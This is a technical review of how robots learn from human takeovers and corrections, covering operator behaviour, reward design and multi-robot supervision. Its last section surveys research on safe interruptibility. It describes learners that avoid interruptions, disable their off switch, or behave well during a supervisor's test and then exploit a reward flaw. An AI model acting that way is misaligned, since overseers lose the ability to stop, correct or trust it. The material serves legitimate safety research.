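A learner can use a task reward to check whether a correction worked. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system with such a reward. A classifier computes the reward from camera images, giving 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The operator watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse.

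HIL-SERL stores experience in two replay buffers. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other collects everything that happens during practice. Corrections go into both. Each training batch draws equally from the two buffers, so corrections appear often in training even when they are rare in practice. The critic learns from these batches in the usual way.

The algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, such as the operator's. Training makes the policy favour actions with high Q-values, with a bonus for variety, but doesn't teach it to imitate the correction.

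This lets the robot improve on the operator. Suppose the operator needs eight steps to set the bowl down and the robot later finds a way that takes five. With γ = 0.9, the operator's first action has a value of 0.9⁷ = 0.48 and the robot's has a value of 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so the policy learns the faster way, whereas a policy that only imitated the operator would continue to take eight steps.

The robots learned to flip an object in a pan, knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, pass objects between two arms, and assemble parts of a computer, a car dashboard, a shelf and a timing belt. Each task took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the robots succeeded nearly every time on almost all of them. Their success rates were on average 101% higher than those of robots trained by imitation on the same amount of human data, and they finished 1.8 times as fast. Luo, Xu and colleagues found the corrections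 crucial for the tasks that are difficult to learn from scratch.

HIL-SERL needs more time when a task is long, because it learns the whole policy by practice. *Res-HIL* keeps a policy trained on 20 demonstrations fixed and learns only an adjustment to its actions. During a takeover, the target for the adjustment is the human's action minus the fixed policy's action. *Res-HIL* compared the two methods on a real arm, starting from the same demonstrations. After 45 minutes, HIL-SERL succeeded 94% of the time at a hard peg insertion, close to Res-HIL's 96%. On two versions of a task that involved routing a cable around a post and plugging it in, HIL-SERL scored 0% on both, while Res-HIL scored 88% and 100%.

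Imitation still helped Res-HIL considerably. On an easy peg insertion, the full method reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the term that imitates human actions, it reached only 20% in half an hour. A correction immediately gives the learner a better action, while from the reward it can learn that its own action failed.

A robot can finish a task quickly in a way the operator didn't want. In another of *Res-HIL*'s tasks, the robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time to avoid damage. HIL-SERL got the lid in every time, but in 16% of trials it pushed the lid straight through. The operator's corrections may have shown the proper order, but HIL-SERL can depart from that order if another way earns the same reward.

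Learning from rewards also requires failures to compare with successes. Every episode in Sirius's data ended in success because the operator intervened to prevent failure. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues tried an established reinforcement learning method on these recordings, and it had difficulty learning useful values, even when they added rewards for corrections and penalties for the steps before them.

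*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) trains robots without a task reward by assuming that human actions are optimal. During a takeover, the method trains the critic to give the human's action a value of +1 and the robot's rejected action a value of −1. Ordinary critic updates, with the reward set to zero, carry these values to earlier steps, and the policy also imitates the human directly. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned from scratch to avoid obstacles or follow a person in no more than 15 minutes.

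The robot's last step before a takeover leads to a state in which the operator's action has a value of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that step gets a value of about 0.9, even if it was the mistake that made the operator take over.

### A bonus that stays with the correction

Q-OIL is designed to prevent this side effect. In *Q-OIL*'s study of operators, corrections were usually far from optimal, so the method uses them as suggestions about what to try. Every step under human control earns a small bonus b on top of the task reward. The bonus encourages the policy to explore near the correction, and the task reward determines whether the correction was good.

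With a single critic, the bonus would reward mistakes. Suppose the arm is above the table, γ is 0.9 and the bonus b is 0.1 for each step of a correction. If the robot steers correctly, it sets the bowl down in five steps, which is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66. If it drifts towards a glass, the operator takes over and needs ten steps to set the bowl down, so the drift should be worth 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. But the ten bonuses are worth 0.65 at the start of the correction, which adds 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.59 to the value of the drift. The total is 0.94, more than the 0.66 for steering correctly, so the robot learns to drift towards the glass.

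Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

Q_task(s, a) moves towards R + γ · (expected Q_task(s′, a′))

Q_opt(s, a) moves towards R + bonus + γ · (expected Q_task(s′, a′))

Here a′ is an action the current policy would choose in the next state. The task critic never sees the bonus. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the present step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic, so the bonus can't travel backwards. The policy learns from the optimistic critic:

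| Action | One critic | Optimistic critic, with a separate task critic |
|---|---|---|
| Robot steers correctly | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Robot drifts towards the glass | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Operator's first corrective step | 1.04 | 0.49 |

The table assumes that the policy would repeat the recorded steps. The correct action is now worth more than the drift, and the corrective step still has its bonus of 0.1. Training also includes a term, with a weight of about 0.1, that makes the policy imitate corrections slightly. Setting b to zero leaves only this term and ordinary reinforcement learning.

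*Q-OIL* shows the same problem on a 20-by-20 grid where a learner must reach a goal. With one critic, the bonus spread to all the squares the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck. With two, the values rose steadily towards the goal. On three simulated arm tasks, the full method worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew.

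The bonus is also meant to fade by itself, because the learner samples its past experience evenly and corrections make up a smaller share of that experience as the robot needs less help. Short training runs may end before the bonus fades. Until then, it can make the policy prefer the operator's action to a slightly better one.

On a real Franka arm, Q-OIL learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10 to 50% higher than the other reinforcement learning methods' rates, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all three tasks. Four other people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL again did best.

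The team also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained VLA that controlled two arms. They kept the VLA fixed and trained a small policy to adjust its actions. They compared this with the same method without the bonus.

| | Bottle into the side pocket of a backpack | Coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the bonus | 0% | 30% |
| Success with Q-OIL | 50% | 70% |
| Steps under human control without the bonus | 25.2% | 23.8% |
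| Steps under human control with Q-OIL | 18.1% | 10.7% |

The backpack result comes from 30 test episodes and is convincing. The coffee result comes from ten, and the difference is only four successes. Q-OIL still needs useful corrections. In simulation, its performance dropped with weaker supervisors, though less than that of the other methods. With perfect supervisors, HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL.

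### Trusting some directions more than others

Q-OIL gives the same bonus to every part of a corrective action. But an operator who lowers a bowl between two glasses has to be precise about its sideways position and may be careless about its speed or the angle of the elbow. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to learn from the corrections which parts of the action need precision.

BEE starts with a VLA that is fine-tuned for the task and then stays fixed. The VLA proposes a chunk of actions, and a small policy adjusts it. When the operator takes over, the software stores both the proposal and the correction. A separate network, the correction model, learns to predict how a person would change a proposal. For each dimension of the action, such as one joint at one time step, it predicts an average change and a standard deviation σ, which is small if people correct that dimension consistently.

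The predicted correction then sets a limit on the policy. If a is the policy's action and â is the VLA's proposal plus the average change, then

ρ = the average over all dimensions of (a − â)² / σ²

and the policy should keep ρ at or below a fixed limit, which was 0.3 in one task. Within that limit, it maximises the critic's Q-value while staying near the VLA's proposal.

Suppose an action has only two dimensions, sideways movement and height, and operators' corrections have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm sideways and 2 cm in height. An action 1 cm to the side of the predicted correction has ρ = (1/0.5)² / 2 = 2, far above the limit. An action 1 cm above or below it has ρ = (1/2)² / 2 = 0.125, which is within the limit. The policy therefore has to follow the operator's sideways corrections closely between the glasses, but it can search for a better way to descend.

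The policy can exceed the limit, but training multiplies ρ by a penalty weight that depends on the state. This weight grows where the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks where it doesn't, so the operator's example counts most in states where the policy still differs from it.

In a task that involved plugging in a phone charger, corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. The correction model's predictions followed the same pattern on recordings it hadn't been trained on.

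Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other methods that keep the VLA fixed. RLT also learns from corrections, but it overwrites the VLA's stored proposal with the human's action. DSRL doesn't use corrections and steers the VLA by choosing the random noise it generates actions from. Every method had 90 episodes on each real task and 45 in simulation. For BEE and RLT, about 20 of these were corrections collected beforehand.

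| Task | VLA alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a bag of snacks | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

Each figure comes from 60 trials. For the charger and the cloth, the team scored only the final, precise part of the task. Operators controlled the robot for 30.5% of training steps with BEE and 49.0% with RLT. RLT catches up on the charger, reaching 96.7% with about three times as much practice, so the table mainly shows how quickly the methods learn.

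DAgger, which imitates the corrections, lowered the VLA's success rate with the charger from 90.0% to 63.3%. HIL-SERL scored 0% on the snack and bowl tasks, and the operator had to control the robot more than 90% of the time. Its comparison with BEE is uneven, because HIL-SERL learned its policy from scratch while BEE began with a VLA trained on hundreds of demonstrations.

Removing parts of BEE affected results most on the snack task. Training the policy directly on raw corrections worked much worse than using the correction model. A correction model that did not receive the VLA's proposal as input did worse still, because it could not separate variation in the VLA's proposals from variation in people's responses. Replacing the separate σ for each dimension with a single limit for the whole action also lowered success sharply.

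The main weakness of this approach is that consistent corrections aren't necessarily right. If an operator always misjudges distance from a particular camera angle, the resulting errors will be consistent, and BEE will enforce them strictly. The correction model also learns only from moments when someone intervened, but the limit applies at other times too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model's estimates are less reliable where corrections are sparse, and they leave tests with several operators to future work.

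### Corrections on a humanoid

Even a skilled operator may start a correction badly when controlling a humanoid. *ROVE* (2026) describes a system from XPENG Robotics in which the operator wears motion-capture equipment and a virtual-reality headset to control a humanoid's body and hands. Before the takeover, the operator tries to match the robot's pose but never matches it exactly. The operator may then pull a hand back or hesitate before making progress. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows.

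The robot loses 1 point for every step and about 500 more for a failed run. When the operator takes over, the larger penalty falls at the end of the adaptation stage, so the critic learns low values for both the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling, while the recovery keeps its higher values. In one comparison, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three trials in 20.

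ROVE's critic is deliberately optimistic, giving more weight to better outcomes. If two recordings pass through similar states and end with total rewards of −100 and −300, an ordinary critic would estimate the average, −200. With a weight of 0.9 on the better outcome, ROVE's critic would estimate −120. Hesitant actions then score poorly because the critic compares them with a good recovery. The critic also learns from videos of people doing the task, which is possible because it estimates the value of states and doesn't need the robot's actions as input.

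The VLA then trains on all the recorded chunks, each labelled by whether its advantage is in the top 30%. *π∗0.6*, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses similar labels in a method called RECAP, but labels human corrections as good regardless of the critic's estimate. This is reasonable if operators are skilled and the controls are easy to use. It also prevents good corrections from being labelled as bad because of errors in the critic.

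Over three rounds of practice and correction, ROVE's success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. It did better on average than the team's version of RECAP, but the two methods used different critics as well as different labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot often moved hesitantly, as the operators had.

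### What each method needs

| Method | Reward or success label | Starting point | What it expects of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | None | Policy trained on demonstrations | Good actions throughout the takeover |
| IWR | None | Policy trained on demonstrations | Good actions, and takeovers at the difficult moments |
| Sirius | None | Policy trained on demonstrations | Good actions and a predictable reaction time |
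| Peng and colleagues' method | None | Nothing | Optimal actions |
| HIL-SERL | Success classifier | 20–30 demonstrations | Corrections that lead to success, for an hour or more |
| Q-OIL | Success reward | 10–20 demonstrations, or a VLA | Corrections that point in a useful direction |
| BEE | Success reward, or a measure of progress | Fine-tuned VLA and about 20 episodes of corrections | Consistency in the dimensions that matter |
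| ROVE | Success label and the end of each adaptation stage | Pretrained VLA | Eventual recovery, even after a poor start |
| π∗0.6 | Success label | Pretrained VLA | Good corrections |

A method without a reward has to rely on the operator's skill. This can work well, as it did for IWR and for the filtered corrections in *I3L*. Imitation made the policy worse for a humanoid that was awkward to control and for a VLA that already succeeded 90% of the time. In both cases, the corrections could do more harm. An engineer can check for such harm with little effort by testing the retrained policy against the old one before collecting another round of corrections.

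A reward reduces the need for operator skill, but somebody has to supply the reward. In three of BEE's four tasks, the operator pressed a button when the robot succeeded. Success is easy to judge for a charger, which is either plugged in or not, but harder to define for a bowl that has to arrive level, unspilled and without frightening anyone nearby. If the operator presses the button whenever the bowl reaches the table, a robot free to depart from the operator's corrections may move less carefully than the operator did.

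## When people intervene and how good their corrections are

Methods that learn from takeovers rely on assumptions about when operators step in and how well they then do the task. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated operators that behave as assumed. Real operators often step in later than simulated ones, and many of their corrections are little better than what the robot was doing.

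### What eight operators did

The most detailed evidence comes from a study in *Q-OIL*. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps, and participants controlled the arm for roughly 40,000 of those steps. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse, which moved the gripper along three axes and opened or closed it.

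The team trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value functions, V_ref and Q_ref, to judge the participants' decisions. The only reward was for success, so a value can be converted into the number of steps remaining. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 0.90 means about 10 steps and a value of 0.74 means about 30.

Relative to the best available action, the robot's latest action was about as good when people took over as when they left it alone. The preceding steps did differ, with V_ref usually levelling off or dropping before a takeover. This pattern held for all eight participants, and the team concludes that people react to a lack of progress over several steps.

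The evidence that single poor actions don't prompt people to intervene is weaker than it looks, because at a discount factor of 0.99, an action that wastes one step lowers the value by only about 1%. This measure would barely change after most poor actions, even if people were reacting to them. The paper also says that participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the finding partly reflects that instruction.

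A larger study on a real arm also found that the timing of corrections depends on more than the movement's efficiency. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, 120 people watched a robot put shapes into matching holes and pushed it by hand when they wanted to correct it, making 3,585 corrections in total. A model predicted the timing better from seven features of the movement, including its direction and smoothness, than from efficiency alone. Both versions of the model received the whole movement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what happened earlier. Many people waited until the movement was nearly over.

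### How good the corrections were

*Q-OIL* scores each corrective action with a ratio:

(steps to success after the operator's action) / (steps to success after the best action)

The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for full demonstrations. If the best action would leave the bowl 10 steps from the table, an action with a ratio of 3.16 would leave it about 32 steps away.

The corrections didn't always improve even on the robot's own action, which is a lower standard. The human's action had a higher Q_ref than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. At 50%, a correction would be as likely to be worse as better.

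The team also measured progress over each stretch of human control:

progress = (steps to go at the start − steps to go at the end) / (length of the stretch)

An operator who makes progress as fast as the reference policy scores 1. If the arm is 20 steps from success when the operator takes over and 15 steps away after ten steps of steering, the score is 0.5. The score was below 1 in 83.0% of the stretches and negative in 30.1%, meaning the arm ended up further from success than when the person took over.

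Some corrections followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned. A person might grasp an object from the left while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right. Both grasps can work, but pushing the arm to the left doesn't help when it is about to succeed on the right. The operator can't see which strategy the policy is developing.

This also casts some doubt on the scores, because the reference critic is itself a learned estimate. If its policy grasps from the right, the critic was trained on few grasps from the left and may undervalue them, so part of the 3.16 could be a difference in style. The critic is probably also less reliable in the unusual states where people tend to intervene. The eight participants may not be typical either, since they were experienced and watched a simulation on a screen. Someone standing beside a real arm can judge depth better,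 and a beginner would probably steer worse.

### A simulated operator based on progress

Researchers can't recruit people for every experiment, so the team turned its main finding into a simulated operator. The chance of an intervention at each step is

α if V_ref(now) − V_ref(k steps ago) < δ

β otherwise

Korkmaz and Bıyık's probit model, by contrast, compares only the actions available at the current moment. *Q-OIL* searched for the k and δ that best predicted the participants' interventions and set α and β from how often people intervened. It used k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377 for every person and task.

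Because δ is negative in the fitted model, the higher intervention probability applies only when the value falls. The simulated operator intervenes with a probability of 60% if the value falls from 0.60 to 0.40 over nine steps, and 38% if it stays at 0.60.

The team tested the model on human data that it hadn't used for fitting:

| Simulated operator intervenes | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions it predicted |
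|---|---|---|
| At random, as often as people did | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| When the robot's action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| When progress is lacking | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress model did best, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted didn't happen, so it is a poor guide to what a particular person will do next.

Its intended use is less demanding. A simulated operator is useful if it leads researchers to the same conclusions about learning methods as real operators would. The team took the 48 runs in which four people had supervised six methods, including Q-OIL, and ranked the methods by final success rate. It then repeated the comparison with each simulated operator and measured how well the rankings agreed:

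ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. With six methods, swapping two neighbours gives ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The progress model reached 1.0, so it ranked all six methods in the same order as the real operators did. The other two agreed less well. HG-DAgger looked better when the simulated operator reacted to poor actions, and HIL-SERL looked better when it intervened at random.

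A random order would match all six ranks once in 720 tries, so luck probably doesn't explain the match. But two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL, and matching ranks don't guarantee similar success rates. The simulated operator seems good enough to choose which methods to test with people first, but it can't replace those tests.

### Reaction delay

Even an attentive operator needs time to notice a problem and respond. *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with seven snapshots from a driving simulator. The car is already out of its lane in the first, but the expert doesn't take over until the fourth. A learner that copies only the takeover is shown how to get back into the lane, but not how to avoid leaving it.

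Their first remedy, backtracking, rewrites the actions before the takeover. It treats the action M steps earlier as correct and replaces the ones in between with a gradual change from that action to the expert's first one. If the wheel was straight (0) four steps before the takeover and the expert steers at −0.8, the three steps in between become −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, so the car learns to start turning earlier. But if the expert's first action was an emergency swerve, the rewritten steps also lead into a swerve.

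Their second remedy splits the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts the situation the car should be in k steps later, and the lower level chooses the steering and braking to get there. A late reaction changes the car's path, but the car will often be back on course by the end of those k steps, so the goal is still worth learning from. A larger k makes this more likely but makes the lower level harder to learn.

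In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured how much delayed intervention reduces policy performance. They trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from a program that intervened with short, medium or long delays. The resulting policies earned average rewards of 4,165, 3,714 and 3,343, respectively.

In the LfDI method, the person rates how late each takeover was. A 1 means the robot had made only a minor mistake, a 2 that it would have crashed within ten steps, a 3 that it needed help at once, and a 4 that help came too late. The software then compares short stretches of driving. The method assumes that a stretch that ended in a takeover rated 3 contains more error than one in which an operator with a tolerance of 3 or lower didn't intervene. From many such comparisons, the software learns a cost for each action,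 so nobody has to decide which steps before a takeover were bad. The policy learns to avoid high-cost actions while also imitating the corrections.

With a human expert supervising a simulated car on a four-lane highway, the results were as follows:

| Method | Drives that ended in a crash or other serious error | Average distance (simulator units) |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | 100% | 130 |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 |
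| LfDI, supervised drives only | 50% | 833 |
| LfDI, with extra unsupervised drives | 34% | 928 |

EIL did poorly because it treats steps as acceptable when the operator doesn't intervene, which is often wrong if the operator is late. LfDI's advantage was smaller at a roundabout, where 24% of its drives ended this way against 36% for HG-DAgger, and at an intersection, where the figures were 40% and 45%. The experimenters also told the expert how much error to tolerate and raised that level over time, so some of the delay was deliberate, but some takeovers were late by accident.

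Operators can also be slow once they have control. They make small, careful movements near a target, and a policy that copies these becomes slow too. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) corrects for this by keeping the operator's path but changing the pace. If the policy normally moves 10 mm per step and the operator moved 2 mm, the training target becomes the point 10 mm further along the operator's path. The method assumes that the slowness comes from the controls, but when the robot is carrying a full bowl of soup, for example, the slow pace may be part of the correction.

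### Attention when little goes wrong

An operator who has had nothing to do for an hour may react more slowly than reaction times measured during active supervision suggest. Most of the evidence comes from outside robot training. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, summarised in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found that as automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people become less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, people may also struggle to understand what has gone wrong and choose the right response.

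Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, had 45 people make five 25-minute trips in a driving simulator over several days. The car steered and braked by itself, and the drivers were responsible for monitoring it. A camera system warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds. Near the end of the last trip, the car failed, without warning, to react to a 10 km/h sign and a construction barrier behind it. At 30 km/h, the driver had 5.8 seconds from the sign to the barrier.

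For 22 of the drivers, the automation had worked perfectly until then. Nineteen of them intervened only after passing the sign or not at all, eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two hit the barrier. Over the five trips, they consistently looked away from the road about 20% of the time, but their glances seemed to get longer. The team didn't test that trend statistically.

The other 23 drivers had an automated car that asked them to take over five times on each trip. They trusted it less (3.21 against 3.54 on a five-point scale), and Nkusi and colleagues report that they also intervened better. The team ran the two groups months apart and didn't assign people to them at random, so other differences between them could have contributed.

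People may stay alert only briefly after an obvious failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked the work of AI software agents rather than robots. They dealt with a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

In robot training, these results matter most once the policy is fairly good, because an arm that fails every minute gives its operator little chance to stop paying attention. Trust doesn't always make people slower to intervene, though. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, people corrected the arm earlier when it seemed more competent, sometimes unnecessarily.

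### Novices and experts

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some experience and 5 experienced operators. They all watched the same recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels, and could intervene once per tunnel by setting a point for it to drive to. The team then simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention.

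Novices intervened earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall, while experienced operators gave it time to free itself. The robot explored more of the tunnel after experienced operators intervened than after novices did. Novices often pointed it in an unhelpful direction, and their help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. But they were about as confident as the experienced operators (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), while people with intermediate experience averaged 4.2. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without human help.

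Five experienced operators are too few for firm conclusions. The statistical analysis also treats each person's four tunnels as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The robot wasn't learning, so the study couldn't measure how an expert's delay in taking over affects training. Late takeovers contain less information about how to avoid the original mistake, so a trainer may want to intervene earlier than someone whose only aim is to finish the mission.

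### Supervising several robots

Since a robot in training needs help only some of the time, one operator could in principle look after several. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load from measurements on a single robot:

load = (number of robots) · (intervention time per robot) / (running time per robot)

In a task with a test tube, the operator intervened for 42 seconds in 1,365 seconds of running time. At that rate, ten robots would take up 31% of the operator's time (10 × 42 / 1,365). The same estimates for three other tasks range from 8.5% to 23.6%.

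These averages leave out watching, noticing and waiting. If the ten test-tube robots need help at independent times, then at any moment while the operator is helping one, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the other nine needs help too. A robot can wait if it is paused, but not if it is about to knock over a glass. The operator also needs time to work out what the next robot is doing. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) notes that Fleet-DAgger, a method for sharing one person's attention among many learning robots, assumes that the person can switch between them immediately. The survey also cites evidence that supervising more robots increases workload and can make people less aware of what is happening.

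People differ in how they divide their attention. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked people's eyes while they watched videos of two robots from six cameras. The gaze patterns shared some features but varied between people and scenes, so a screen layout that suits one operator may distract another.

The number of robots can also change during a shift. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which disappeared partway through, and asked which colour it had been. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. But after a small decrease, people tended to report at least as much workload as after no change, even though several said that a reduction came as a relief. When the number jumped by eight or more, accuracy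 fell. The participants only had to spot a missing drone, whereas someone training robots also has to decide what to do about each problem and do it well.

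## Whether training on interruptions leads a robot to avoid or seek them

An operator's interventions change how much reward a robot collects, so a robot trained to collect more reward may learn to influence the interventions. It might learn to work where the operator can't see it, or to get into trouble because being rescued leads to success. Neither requires a drive for self-preservation, since training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward.

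*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so going out earns about 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay in, even though its designers rated the outdoor work higher and nobody had objected to how it did that work.

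### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

executed policy = θ · I(s) · π_INT + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π

Here π is the robot's own policy, and π_INT is the interruption policy, such as "stop moving". I(s) is 1 in states where the operator calls for an interruption and 0 elsewhere, and θ is the probability that the robot responds to the call. The policy π is safely interruptible if, after training on experience that includes interruptions, it approaches the best policy for a world without them, so that the robot comes to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

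This definition concerns what the robot learns, because the interruption itself overrides π. It also assumes that the task's reward is correct and that interruptions carry no information about the task. These assumptions are reasonable when someone stops the robot because of rain or a full shelf, but not when they stop it because the arm is about to break a glass, unless the reward already accounts for broken glasses.

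The proof requires θ to start below 1 and rise towards it, because a robot that is interrupted every time it tries an action never learns what that action leads to. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − 1/ln t, where t counts time steps. After a million steps, or 14 hours at 20 steps a second, the robot would still ignore the button in 7% of the steps in which someone pressed it, which would be unacceptable in an emergency stop. In practice, operators may provide the missing experience by sometimes letting the robot continue.

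### The doorway example

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long one worth 7, with no discounting. At a doorway on the short route, the operator turns the robot back half the time, and it then gets a return of 0. The route the robot learns to take depends on how its algorithm values arriving at the doorway.

| Algorithm | Value it uses for the doorway | Result | Route learned |
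|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | The value of the action carried out there | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | Long |
| Q-learning | The highest value of any action there | The larger of 10 and 0, which is 10 | Short |
| Safe-Sarsa | The value of the action the robot's own policy would choose | 10, once the policy prefers to go through | Short |

Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, learns the value of what the robot actually does, including when it is interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the robot keeps trying every action in every state while gradually favouring the best ones. They also prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but that changing one term of its update, as in Safe-Sarsa, makes it so.

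A robot that ignores interruptions earns less reward while they continue. The Q-learning robot keeps going to the doorway and averages a reward of 5 per trip, while the Sarsa robot gets 7. The Q-learning robot has learned the right route for afterwards if the operator is there only during a month of building work. But if the doorway is always crowded, the long route is better, and the Q-learning robot won't take it.

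These guarantees apply after unlimited practice, in small worlds where the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version for an idealised learner that can handle any deterministic computable world. No computer could run this learner, but they offer it as a counterexample to the concern that a very capable learner would resist shutdown. They leave open whether all policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can have the property.

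### What the log says about a stop

Q-learning arrives at 10 only if the software logs the operator's override as the action the robot carried out.

| What the log says when the operator turns the robot back | Q-learning's value for the short route | Route learned |
|---|---|---|
| The robot carried out "turn back" and got 0 | 10 | Short |
| The episode ended at the doorway with 0 | 5 | Long |
| The robot carried out "go through" and got 0 | 5 | Long |

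In the second row, half of the robot's arrivals at the doorway earn no reward. Q-learning can't distinguish this from a doorway with a trapdoor, so it learns a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The third row has the same effect because the log attributes the result of the operator's choice to the robot's choice.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted attempts is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if the operator turns the robot back only when the floor beyond the door is wet, the remaining data come only from dry days. Switching off learning when the robot is stopped may not help either because, as *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out, the attempt still ends with less reward. The paper proposes moving the learner into a simulation during the interruption, where it continues to collect reward as if it had not been interrupted.

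### Agents whose actions are modified

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to anything that can make the executed action differ from the one the policy selected. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the policy is π. This function can represent an operator's override, a speed limit or a damaged motor. It can also depend on the whole policy, for example when a supervisor tests the policy in simulation before letting it run.

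A learner can reduce human interventions in two ways. It can move to states where they are less likely, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also choose actions that don't trigger them in its current state, for example by behaving well only during the supervisor's tests.

Langlois and Everitt prove that neither Q-learning nor Virtual Sarsa, their equivalent of Safe-Sarsa, learns to avoid or seek interruptions. Ordinary Sarsa takes future interruptions into account but ignores any interruption of its present action. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward have an incentive both to avoid interruptions and to seek them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had attributed the difference between algorithms to whether they are on-policy, meaning that they learn about the policy they are following, but both versions of Sarsa are on-policy and they behave differently.

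The team tested this in a toy environment with a flawed reward. The learner chooses to work in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the other. In simulation, doing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the same behaviors earn 2 and 3. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the learner to abort, with a penalty of 3. The averages below follow from these rules.

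| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but has to abort | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Does the task properly | Does the task properly | 1.8 |

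Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and move towards those that earn the most reward. Here they found a policy that passes the test and then exploits the flaw when acting in reality. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the learners with the lowest reward arguably preferable, because they reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

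Two further tests used small grids. In one, a supervisor might stop the learner on its way to a goal, but the learner could prevent this by first disabling its off switch. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left it alone. In the other, the learner could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions were random. This time Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa made the mistake of drinking it, because an algorithm that ignores modifications also ignores damage to itself.

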